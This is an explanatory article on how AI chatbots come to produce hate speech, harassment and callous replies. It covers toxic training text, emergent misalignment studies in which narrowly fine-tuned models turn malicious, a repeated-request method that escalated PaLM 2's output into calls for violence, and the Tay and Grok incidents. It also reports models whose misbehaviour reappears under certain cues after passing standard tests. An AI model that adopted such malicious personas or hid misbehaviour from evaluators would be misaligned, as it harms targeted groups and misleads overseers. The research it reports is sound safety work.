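# Hate speech, harassment and emotionally insensitive replies from AI communication systems

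## What are these three harms, and how does a chatbot produce a reply?

AI communication systems are programs that write or send messages to people. They include general chatbots, AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations), automated customer-service systems, and generators that draft posts, emails or articles. Most of the newer ones are built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These systems sometimes hurt people by producing hate speech, harassing them, or answering a grieving or frightened person with a reply that is polite and accurate but callous. These harms arise in different ways, and a remedy for one may not reduce another.

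### Three harms and three kinds of victim

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. For example, a chatbot produces hate speech if it answers a question about a neighbourhood by calling the followers of one religion born criminals. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. This excludes attacks on governments, public officials or religious doctrines. It is a working definition, since international human rights law has no universal one, and it covers far more than the law forbids. *Special considerations for hate speech*, guidance from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), notes that freedom of expression protects much hate speech, even when it is deeply offensive.

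Harassment is abusive, threatening or unwanted sexual communication aimed at a particular person. An AI companion that keeps sending sexual messages after the user has asked it to stop is harassing that user, whatever the user's religion or race. Hate speech usually targets everyone who shares a trait such as religion or race, but the UN definition also covers an attack on one person based on their identity. A threat to a named woman that also demeans her for her faith is therefore both hate speech and harassment.

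An insensitive reply ignores, dismisses or mishandles the feelings or situation of the person receiving it. Suppose a man writes to a shop to return his daughter's birthday present because she has died, and the reply thanks him for his feedback and wishes him a great day. The reply contains no offensive words. Real cases like this predate today's chatbots. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, quote a person who kept receiving maternity advertisements after a miscarriage and could not make the app stop. Another person opened a photo app at work, saw that it had picked out a picture of their dead mother, and could not concentrate afterwards. Maternity advertisements are harmless to most people who see them. The advertisements and the photo hurt because of what had happened to the people who saw them, and a list of forbidden words cannot detect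 this kind of harm.

The victim may be the user, a named person outside the conversation, or a group. A user at least sees the reply and can complain or leave. If a schoolgirl's classmate has a chatbot write insults about her, she may never see the conversation and has no account from which to report it. Damage to a group is harder to locate, because a demeaning text can shape what readers believe about millions of people who never read it.

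### From a message to a reply

A woman might write to an airline's chatbot that her husband died on Tuesday and that she needs to cancel his seat. Her message is only a small part of the text the model receives. The system prompt comes first and contains the operator's standing instructions, which here might require a cheerful tone and an offer of a new date before any talk of refunds. The conversation so far comes next. Many systems also search a store of documents and add whatever looks relevant, such as the refund policy, or a page on bereavement if the airline has written one and the search finds it. All this text together is called the context. Software formats it as a dialogue between a user and an assistant that ends where the assistant's next turn should begin.

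The model then continues the document. For every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every word or fragment of a word) it calculates a probability of coming next. After "I am so sorry for your", the word "loss" might get 0.9 and "inconvenience" 0.03. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

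P(reply | context) = P(word 1 | context) × P(word 2 | context, word 1) × P(word 3 | context, words 1–2) × …

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, distinguish always choosing the most probable word from drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities. They warn that the first method can entrench the majority's view, as when a model defines a family as a married man and woman with children. Random drawing gives more variety but occasionally produces an improbable reply. If one reply in a million is vile and a service sends fifty million a day, about fifty people a day receive a vile reply, so a tester learns little about the risk from a single decent answer.

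Some operators next pass the draft through an output classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as hateful or not hateful. Many classifiers produce a toxicity score, an estimate of how likely readers are to find the text rude, hateful or abusive. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the draft, replaces it with a stock refusal or generates another. Classifiers also produce false positives, marking harmless text as harmful, and Weidinger and colleagues report that toxicity tools do this more often with text from historically marginalised groups. The classifier probably wouldn't help the widow, because a breezy offer to move her husband's flight to a later date would score close to zero.

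The last step is delivery, and the effect of a reply depends partly on where it appears. A reply in a private chat has one reader, while a post from an automated social media account may have millions. In a continuing chat, each reply also becomes part of the context for the next, so one bad reply can lead to others. The classifier is only one of several safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

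### Where the probabilities come from

Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its language ability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes how the model gets the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article or a forum thread, and learns to predict the rest. To predict a forum quarrel well, it has to capture how the people in it talk, including the unpleasant ones. The pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant if its input looks like a conversation with a helpful one. An early method placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

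Post-training teaches the model to behave as an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues, collect ratings of its answers from people or other AI systems, and adjust its internal numbers to make preferred answers more probable and harmful ones less so. Marks and colleagues describe the model as remaining a predictor throughout, with post-training refining the character whose words it predicts. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, post-training makes the model unlikely to write a hateful sentence, but the model is still able to write one.

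Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it within post-training, and a business that buys access to a finished model may fine-tune it again, for example on its own service transcripts so that replies match its house style. Small sets can have wide effects. Marks and colleagues discuss models that developers trained only to write insecure computer code and that then expressed a wish to harm people, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A system prompt, unlike training, doesn't change the model's internal numbers. It shapes replies only while it is in the context, which makes it easy to change but also easy to get wrong.

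### Templates and keyword rules

Older systems send messages that staff wrote in advance, using rules to choose between them. For example, if a customer's text contains "cancel", the system sends a message that regrets losing a customer and offers ten per cent off the next trip. Staff can read every message before launch, so the system will hardly ever send hate speech unless someone wrote it into a message or the template copies in a user's own words. These systems usually fail by being insensitive. A customer who writes that they need to cancel because someone has died will still get the discount offer, because the rule checks only for the word "cancel".

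Organisations still send many messages this way, including appointment reminders, renewal notices, birthday offers and replies to complaints. Many products combine the two methods. *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of users' conversations with Replika, notes that this widely used AI companion combines generative AI with dialogue scripts. Anyone investigating a hurtful reply therefore has to establish which part of the system produced it. If it came from a template, editing one sentence may fix the problem. A language model may have produced the sentence for the first time and may never repeat it, so the investigator has to examine the context, training and filters that made it possible.

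### Why intent is a poor test

People judge a cruel remark partly by what the speaker meant, and intent also matters in much of the law. The Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance on when incitement to hatred should count as a crime, has a six-part test: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm. The *One-pager on “incitement to hatred”* (2022), which summarises it, states that negligence and recklessness are not enough. A chatbot's reply could be as vicious and as public as any human speech and still not meet the test, because nobody intended it.

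*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) explains why intent matters in law. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors of online threats to show that defendants understood the fear they were causing, because a looser rule would frighten people out of lawful speech. A program has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin would hold its output to objective standards and treat foreseeable consequences as if the program had intended them. Their reasoning is persuasive about the program but less so about the company behind it, which can censor the program out of fear. Weidinger and colleagues describe the likely result, a system that avoids one risk but helps to erase history by not replying to the words "the Holocaust was".

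Dropping intent leaves four things that an observer can examine.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an utterance's wording, its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, but its purpose is to make a request, and its effects may differ from that purpose if, for example, someone throws the salt. For language models, Corvi and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, base meaning on how human readers understand the words by ordinary conventions, and reject the view of many philosophers that purpose lies in the speaker's mind. A reply can therefore demean a group even if nobody meant it to.

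Readers disagree, though, and knowing the setting resolves some of the disagreement. Weidinger and colleagues observe that the same factual statement may be sex education in one setting and profanity in another, and that some reclaimed slurs are acceptable only from members of the group concerned. A chatbot belongs to no such group, which seems a good reason for it to avoid those words.

A foreseeable effect is one that a reasonable designer would have expected. An airline will certainly hear from bereaved customers, so a chatbot that greets them with a sales offer is a foreseeable failure, even if nobody predicted its exact words.

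A chatbot's reply also depends on choices made by the people who built and run the system. Ayres and Balkin list duties of care in selecting training material, filtering harmful output, testing, and updating the system as problems appear. They divide these duties among the firms that may separately pretrain a model, fine-tune it and offer it to the public. Their example is defamation. A callous condolence will often break no law, but the same list can help locate its cause. The list also answers part of a puzzle that *Chatting with Bots* (2024) takes from the philosopher Nickel, who holds that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons, companies or nobody. When a daughter passes on her father's message, the words come from him. No human approved the chatbot's sentence, but several people made decisions that made it more or less likely.

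Intent still matters when judging humans, including someone who instructs a chatbot to write abuse about a neighbour. Courts have long had to deal with machine output that has no speaker. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026) contrasts a 2003 American ruling that treated Google's rankings as protected opinion with a 2014 European ruling that treated search results as data processing, open to requests for deletion.

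### The harms in earlier taxonomies

Researchers had classified much of this before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, finished their survey in the summer of 2021 and sorted 21 risks into six areas. They placed "toxic language" under discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, and marked it as already observed, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted hate speech on Twitter, among other cases. They attributed toxic language to models accurately reflecting the language in their training data. The entry covers identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit content, so it includes both hate speech and harassment. The survey has no entry for insensitive replies. The nearest area, human-computer interaction harms, covers misplaced trust, manipulation and stereotyped personas.

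A year later, Shelby and colleagues published a review of 172 articles and frameworks on all kinds of algorithmic systems, which identified five types of harm: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. Because they started from what happens to people, their types separate the three harms more clearly. They also warn that a single case may involve several harms.

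| Harm | Weidinger and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Toxic language | Demeaning social groups (representational) |
| Harassment | Toxic language | Technology-facilitated violence (interpersonal) |
| Insensitive reply | No entry of its own | Diminished health and well-being (interpersonal) |

The older DeepMind taxonomy was more influential. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many such lists, used it as its starting framework, partly because it was among the most cited. Later lists written for online safety tend to list the harms separately. Netsafe's *AI and Online Safety*, a discussion paper from New Zealand's online safety organisation, has separate categories for hate and discrimination, for cyberbullying and harassment, and for harm to health and well-being. The last category includes chatbots that give "contextually inappropriate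 information".

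## How do language models learn to write hate speech?

According to Weidinger and colleagues, models produce toxic language because they accurately reflect the text they learned from. That is still the best short answer, but it doesn't explain why a model sometimes continues an innocent prompt with toxic text, or why a chatbot that normally declines to insult anyone will do so when given a character to play. It also doesn't explain emergent misalignment.

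### Abuse in the training text

In pretraining, the model receives a penalty of −log P(word | preceding text) for every word. The penalty is small if the model gave the actual next word a high probability, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. The same formula applies to insults as to any other word. Suppose a certain kind of forum post complains about immigrants, and in two out of ten such posts the next word is a particular insult. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives that insult a probability of 0.2. If the model gave it a probability of zero, the penalty in those two cases would be infinite.

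A language model can produce a hateful sentence that was not in its training data. Ashique KhudaBukhsh, a computer scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, gave ABC News an example in *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content* (Guarino, 2025). Some training text treats the extermination of pests as acceptable, other text likens a group of people to cockroaches, and a model may connect the two. This explanation is plausible, but he gave it in an interview, and the article cites no experiment to support it.

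Some of the text that language models learn from is abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored the toxicity of two collections of about eight million web documents each. One was the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, an early language model, and the other was a public imitation of it. The researchers classed 2.1% of the imitation's documents as toxic and 4.3% of OpenAI's, or about 340,000, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive forums. GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 documents that also circulated on a political forum that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 that circulated on a banned forum called WhiteRights.

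### Perspective's toxicity score

Eight million documents were too many to read, so Gehman and colleagues scored them with Perspective API, an automated service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues counted texts that scored 0.5 or higher as toxic.

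Perspective measures incivility, which overlaps only partly with hate speech. Classifiers of this kind rely heavily on offensive words, so swearing at a referee can score high, while a courteous argument that one ethnic group should lose the vote may score low. Earlier work cited by Gehman and colleagues found that these classifiers can also wrongly flag harmless sentences like "I'm a gay man" and text in African American English. When three members of Gehman's team judged samples by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of human-written documents and 80% of GPT-2's output.

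Perspective, the tool that produced the older figures, is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score new models with it, so comparisons with the older figures will be rough at best.

### RealToxicityPrompts

To test how models behave after such training, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the public collection, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 77,000 of these prompts were not toxic. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt, and Perspective scored the results.

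Their main measure is expected maximum toxicity:

expected maximum toxicity = average over all prompts of the highest score among that prompt's 25 continuations

In an example with three prompts and 25 continuations for each, one prompt has 24 continuations that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.80, so its maximum is 0.80. The maximums for the other two prompts are 0.40 and 0.30. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the three, (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.50. Gehman and colleagues also report the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation, which here is one in three. A single continuation out of 75 accounts for more than half of the first figure and all of the second, so both figures describe a model's worst output rather than its typical output.

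For GPT-3, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.52 after non-toxic ones. Half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, and across the five models the share ranged from 44% to 60%. The risk per attempt is much lower. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 50% chance over 25 attempts would mean about 2.7% per attempt, since 1 − (1 − 0.027)^25 is roughly 0.5. Some harmless-looking prompts led all five models to produce toxic text. Many of these contained an opening quotation mark or broke off in a phrase such as "full of", where an insult presumably often comes next in web text.

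These figures alone don't prove that toxic training text was the cause, but a further experiment provides stronger evidence. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents, using toxic ones in one version and non-toxic ones in another. Before this extra training, 48% of non-toxic prompts had at least one toxic continuation. That share rose to 77% in the version trained on toxic documents and fell to 23% in the version trained on non-toxic ones. Removing toxic text before pretraining is a different measure, with its own drawbacks.

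RealToxicityPrompts gives good evidence that language models learn to write abuse during pretraining. It tells us almost nothing about how often current chatbots write hate speech, because the older models it tested had not been post-trained as assistants and its scores don't separate hatred of groups from ordinary swearing.

### Assigned characters

Post-training makes abusive replies unlikely, but how unlikely still depends on the context. If the context identifies the speaker as a certain person, words typical of that person become more likely. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande et al., 2023), an early study of this effect, found that instructing ChatGPT to answer as various named people made its replies more toxic without any retraining, to a degree that depended on the person. An operator's system prompt can likewise set a tone for every user at once, as with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

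Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, told four newer, openly available models in the system prompt to be evil, then asked them ordinary users' questions. Another model rated the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100, and the average was about 50. A high rating could reflect dangerous advice or deceit as easily as contempt for a religion, so the average indicates how far an instruction can shift behaviour in general and is not a rate of hate speech.

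### Escalation over repeated requests

KhudaBukhsh's group studied hateful output directly in *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2024). They started with a mild sentence about a religious, national or ethnic group, asked a model for a more toxic version, and repeated the request on each new version until the model's safety system stopped the exchange or the text repeated itself. They covered 1,266 such groups and mainly tested Google's PaLM 2, with its adjustable filter at the most permissive setting.

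Of 75,960 runs, 70,477 produced at least one toxic rewrite, and the average run lasted about five rewrites. PaLM 2 blocked 23.8% of opening requests about religious groups, compared with 10.75% for nationalities and 5.41% for ethnic groups. About two thirds of the rewrites contained words such as "should" or "must", often followed by a call for violence, though none of the starting sentences mentioned violence.

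The requests named no other targets but left the model free to add them. It repeatedly added women, immigrants and LGBTQ people, none of whom appeared in the starting sentences. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a later study of the same data, also found attacks on people with health conditions. Jews were a frequent target across several models. Dutta and colleagues used a language model to check 10,484 rewrites that mentioned the Holocaust, and it classified 94.9% of them as misrepresenting the event. A manual check of 200 rewrites was consistent with this result.

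Every user in this experiment asked for toxic text, so the results don't show that PaLM 2 would have produced any unprompted. But the requests didn't dictate the choice of additional targets, and learned associations are the obvious explanation for it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the procedure, and Google strengthened PaLM 2's safeguards after hearing of the results. *An Explainability-Based Audit Framework for Implicit Bias*, a later paper from KhudaBukhsh's group, compares such audits to a game of cat and mouse because developers update safeguards as researchers find weaknesses.

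### Emergent misalignment

In all the cases so far, either the training text contained abuse or someone asked the model to produce it. Emergent misalignment can occur when neither the fine-tuning examples nor the later questions contain any abuse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues used only programming examples to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, where the original GPT-4o had given none. Some answers recommended violence, and some said that AI should enslave humanity.

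In a control experiment in the 2025 conference version of *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues gave the same kind of insecure code a harmless purpose, such as a lesson in computer security, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The cause was apparently the sort of assistant the training examples portrayed, one that would hand over such code without a warning.

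Wishing to enslave humanity is not hate speech under the definition used here, because humanity is not a group that shares a religion, race or similar trait. The *Nature* result still matters because a business that fine-tunes a chatbot on flawed material from its own narrow field could in principle weaken restraints it did not mean to change.

### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) investigates why fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it malicious in other fields. The team, at OpenAI, first showed that the task doesn't have to involve code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o malicious in other fields, while fine-tuning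 on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed in much the same way, so the effect can't come only from losing the ability to refuse.

They then compared the model's internal activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. As a language model reads, it computes long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that breaks these lists down into features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model read pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features. The search went like this:

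1. They put the same 44 questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and artificially strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, to see which of them caused malicious answers.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, and checked that weakening these reduced malicious answers in the fine-tuned models.
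4. They looked up the texts that activated each feature most.

The tenth-ranked feature was the most powerful. It responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

Strengthening a feature means adding it to the model's activity at each word:

new activity = old activity + strength × feature direction

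Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, while models that had become malicious largely stopped giving malicious answers when the feature was weakened. They limited these changes so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, which makes it unlikely that they had simply broken the model. Strengthening the feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, which other features could produce.

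One explanation is that pretraining teaches the model many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers reinforces whatever makes those answers more likely, including a bad character, and the model also picks up that character's other habits. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which post-training refines the character whose words the model predicts.

The change was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become malicious after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, although the paper gives 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not returned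 to their original level after 180 steps.

Such repairs may only hide the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which this happened with some remedies. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when the context contained certain cues. Wang and colleagues' tests don't rule this out.

The experiment also did not test specifically for hate speech, although the name "toxic persona" might suggest that it did. The 44 questions cover health, dangerous activities, unethical advice, the pursuit of power and similar subjects. Answers were graded for malice towards humans and for illegal or unethical suggestions, with no separate category for attacks on particular groups. The feature may well make hate speech more likely, given the texts that activate it, but Wang and colleagues did not report how often the model produced hate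 speech.

### The dispute over the cause

Li and colleagues argue that the misbehaviour spreads from the training examples to similar prompts, like any other learned behaviour, and that one can predict where it will appear. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations. For each of 822 user questions, they measured how far the original model's internal activity lay from the average for the training examples. They then compared these distances with how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were.

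Questions further from the training data generally drew answers that were less evil, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73. This statistic compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. The result is impressive, but it looks somewhat stronger than it is because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out a lot of noise, and reported the layer of the model where the correlation was strongest. The automated ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.60).

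Rewriting the same training content from advice into code, or from code into advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. That would be odd if the content alone determined which character the model adopts. Another experiment tested whether different kinds of bad training push a model in one common direction. A model with bad medical training gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found after insecure-code training raised it to 15.3%.

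Their case against the persona account itself is weaker. Models that they only instructed to be evil showed no such link with distance on average, which Li and colleagues take as proof that fine-tuning does something else. But the correlations behind that average range from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. An instruction to be evil also applies to every question, whereas a character learned from medical examples could appear most strongly in conversations that resemble them. Both sides might then be right, with distance predicting where the bad character appears and the feature explaining part of what it does there. Li and colleagues do rule out, at least for the models they tested, a single evil direction that every harmful dataset strengthens equally.

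In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona features in four open models that increased misalignment when strengthened and reduced it when weakened. Strengthening one feature in Google's Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening a feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model reduced its misaligned answers to about 1%. Features picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect, so the persona features are a cause of the behaviour.

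To find out where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated them most. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and much sarcastic opinion writing. Fine-tuning models on such documents was not enough to turn them bad. The misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and in that case a third of the answers were incoherent. When models were instead fine-tuned on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini had invented using the same documents as inspiration, the rate reached 10.4% in one model, with most answers still coherent. Invented pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model, so the villainous content contributed to the misalignment.

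This result can be reconciled with the older GPT-2 experiment, in which toxic documents made the model more toxic, because the experiments differed in several ways. GPT-2 only predicted text, and Gehman and colleagues trained it on far more documents and scored its continuations for toxicity. Vetter and colleagues trained finished assistants and looked for malicious answers to questions. One reasonable interpretation of both results is that web text teaches a model how abusive people write, while examples written as an assistant's answers teach it that the assistant is such a person. Vetter and colleagues suggest something similar, but they could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style. They also did not test pretraining, so their result does not justify leaving hateful documents in a training set.

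*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) concludes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, in addition to any shift towards a bad one. Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a questionnaire on morality as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale 19% of the time originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A model that speaks in cruder, more absolute terms might be more willing to condemn whole groups, but a questionnaire about moral values can't establish that.

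### Does the misbehaviour include hate speech?

Most of this work measures malice in general, but two studies come closer to hate speech. In one of them, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on false answers to trivia questions, with no toxic examples, and then asked them about subjects where hate speech is a real risk, such as religion and gender equality. GPT-4o's average toxicity score rose from 0.18 to 0.26, and that of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.20 to 0.32. These averages are still low, though, and a toxicity score doesn't distinguish contempt for women from general rudeness.

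Domingues and colleagues separate the behaviours. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, of which abusive content and discrimination matter most here. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and left out test items from the same field as the training data. They express each change as a share of the room for getting worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

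If a model gave abusive answers to 10% of items before fine-tuning and 37% afterwards, the shift would be 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30. A shift of 0 means no change.

| Model | Abusive content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.01 |
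| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning on the same questions with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers were responsible. This is the best evidence so far that emergent misalignment can extend to abuse and prejudice, but the test does not quite measure hate speech. Many items are designed to elicit bad behaviour, the discrimination items compare a reply with a reference answer, and a model can fail them without writing anything a reader would call hateful. Ministral's figures may also be too high, because fine-tuning made the model less capable overall.

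The models differed greatly, with no clear connection to size. The two newest barely changed, but better safety training may not be the reason, since Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture.

They also compared their results with those from the eight questions that most researchers in this field have used since Betley and colleagues introduced them. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. A developer who ran only those questions after fine-tuning would have missed the rise in discrimination.

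## Why did Tay and Grok post hate speech in public?

Few people besides the researchers saw the results of the laboratory fine-tuning experiments, but two well-known chatbots have produced hate speech in front of a large audience. Microsoft's Tay did so on Twitter in March 2016, and Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did so on X (formerly Twitter) in July 2025. Both companies had tested their bots beforehand. Microsoft blamed hostile users, and xAI blamed a faulty code update.

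### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's research and Bing teams built Tay to sound like a 19-year-old American woman and released it on 23 March 2016. Tay was meant for research into "conversational training", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. The company had some reason for confidence, because its similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had held 40 million conversations without a major incident. It had also built filters for Tay, studied how different groups of users got on with it, and stress-tested it.

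Some users soon discovered that Tay would repeat text on request, and they gave it racist and sexist statements to repeat. Others sent it abuse. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reproduces some of Tay's posts. At 8:32 on the first evening Tay posted that humans were "super cool". By noon the next day it had posted that it hated everybody, that feminists should die and that Hitler was right. The change took more than twelve hours, judging by the timestamps on these posts, although Rivas and colleagues write that it took minutes. Microsoft deleted many of the posts and took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch, after it had posted more than 96,000 times. On 30 March staff accidentally switched it back on during testing, then withdrew it again.

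In its first statement, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, who led Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the attackers had exploited a specific vulnerability. Microsoft did not reveal what it was (The Next Web, 2016).

It is unclear how much Tay learned from its users. A bot can copy an abusive sentence, or reply with abuse later in the same conversation, without any lasting change to its model. One person's abuse can affect the replies a stranger receives only if the company trains the model on what users write. Rivas and colleagues believe this happened with Tay. They write that every new conversation went into a database and that the model trained on it, with no filter on what it learned. But they did not work on Tay and relied on earlier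 publications.

Copying explains many of the worst posts, but not all of them. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay might have learned this from other users that day or from the public data Microsoft had collected before launch. To settle this, Microsoft would have to show how Tay answered the same neutral questions from new users early and late in the 16 hours it was online. Without that comparison, the popular story that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist is plausible but unproven.

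### Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025

Anyone on X can ask Grok a question by tagging its account in a post, and Grok replies publicly. In mid-May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points out that there is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers. That month Grok also posted unfounded doubts about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

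xAI attributed the South African replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, which The Decoder (2025) reports someone made in the early hours of 14 May. The company restored the old prompt, began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

### Grok, July 2025

In June Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it stated, correctly, that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. He promised an overhaul. The events of July followed in this order (times are Pacific):

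- 4 July: Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".
- 6 July: xAI added a line to the published system prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Another new line told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.
- 7 July, about 11 pm: by xAI's later account, a code update began adding a further set of old instructions.
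- 8 July: Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, and at 3:13 pm it switched the bot off.
- 9 July: Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI released a new model, Grok 4, as it had already planned to.
- 12 July: xAI apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior" and published its explanation.

Grok's best-known posts began after an account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, probably a fake, called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok linked this to the Jewish surname, using a stock antisemitic phrase. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reported that Grok also posted that the account's owner appeared in a video, which had been online since 2021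 and showed an apparently unrelated woman. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded Grok into posting worse comments. CBS News reported that Grok posted several times that it had been wrong about Steinberg and then went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

### xAI's explanation

When someone tags Grok, the model receives its instructions and the thread containing the tag. xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model writes anything. The update added outdated instructions to the current ones and was active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

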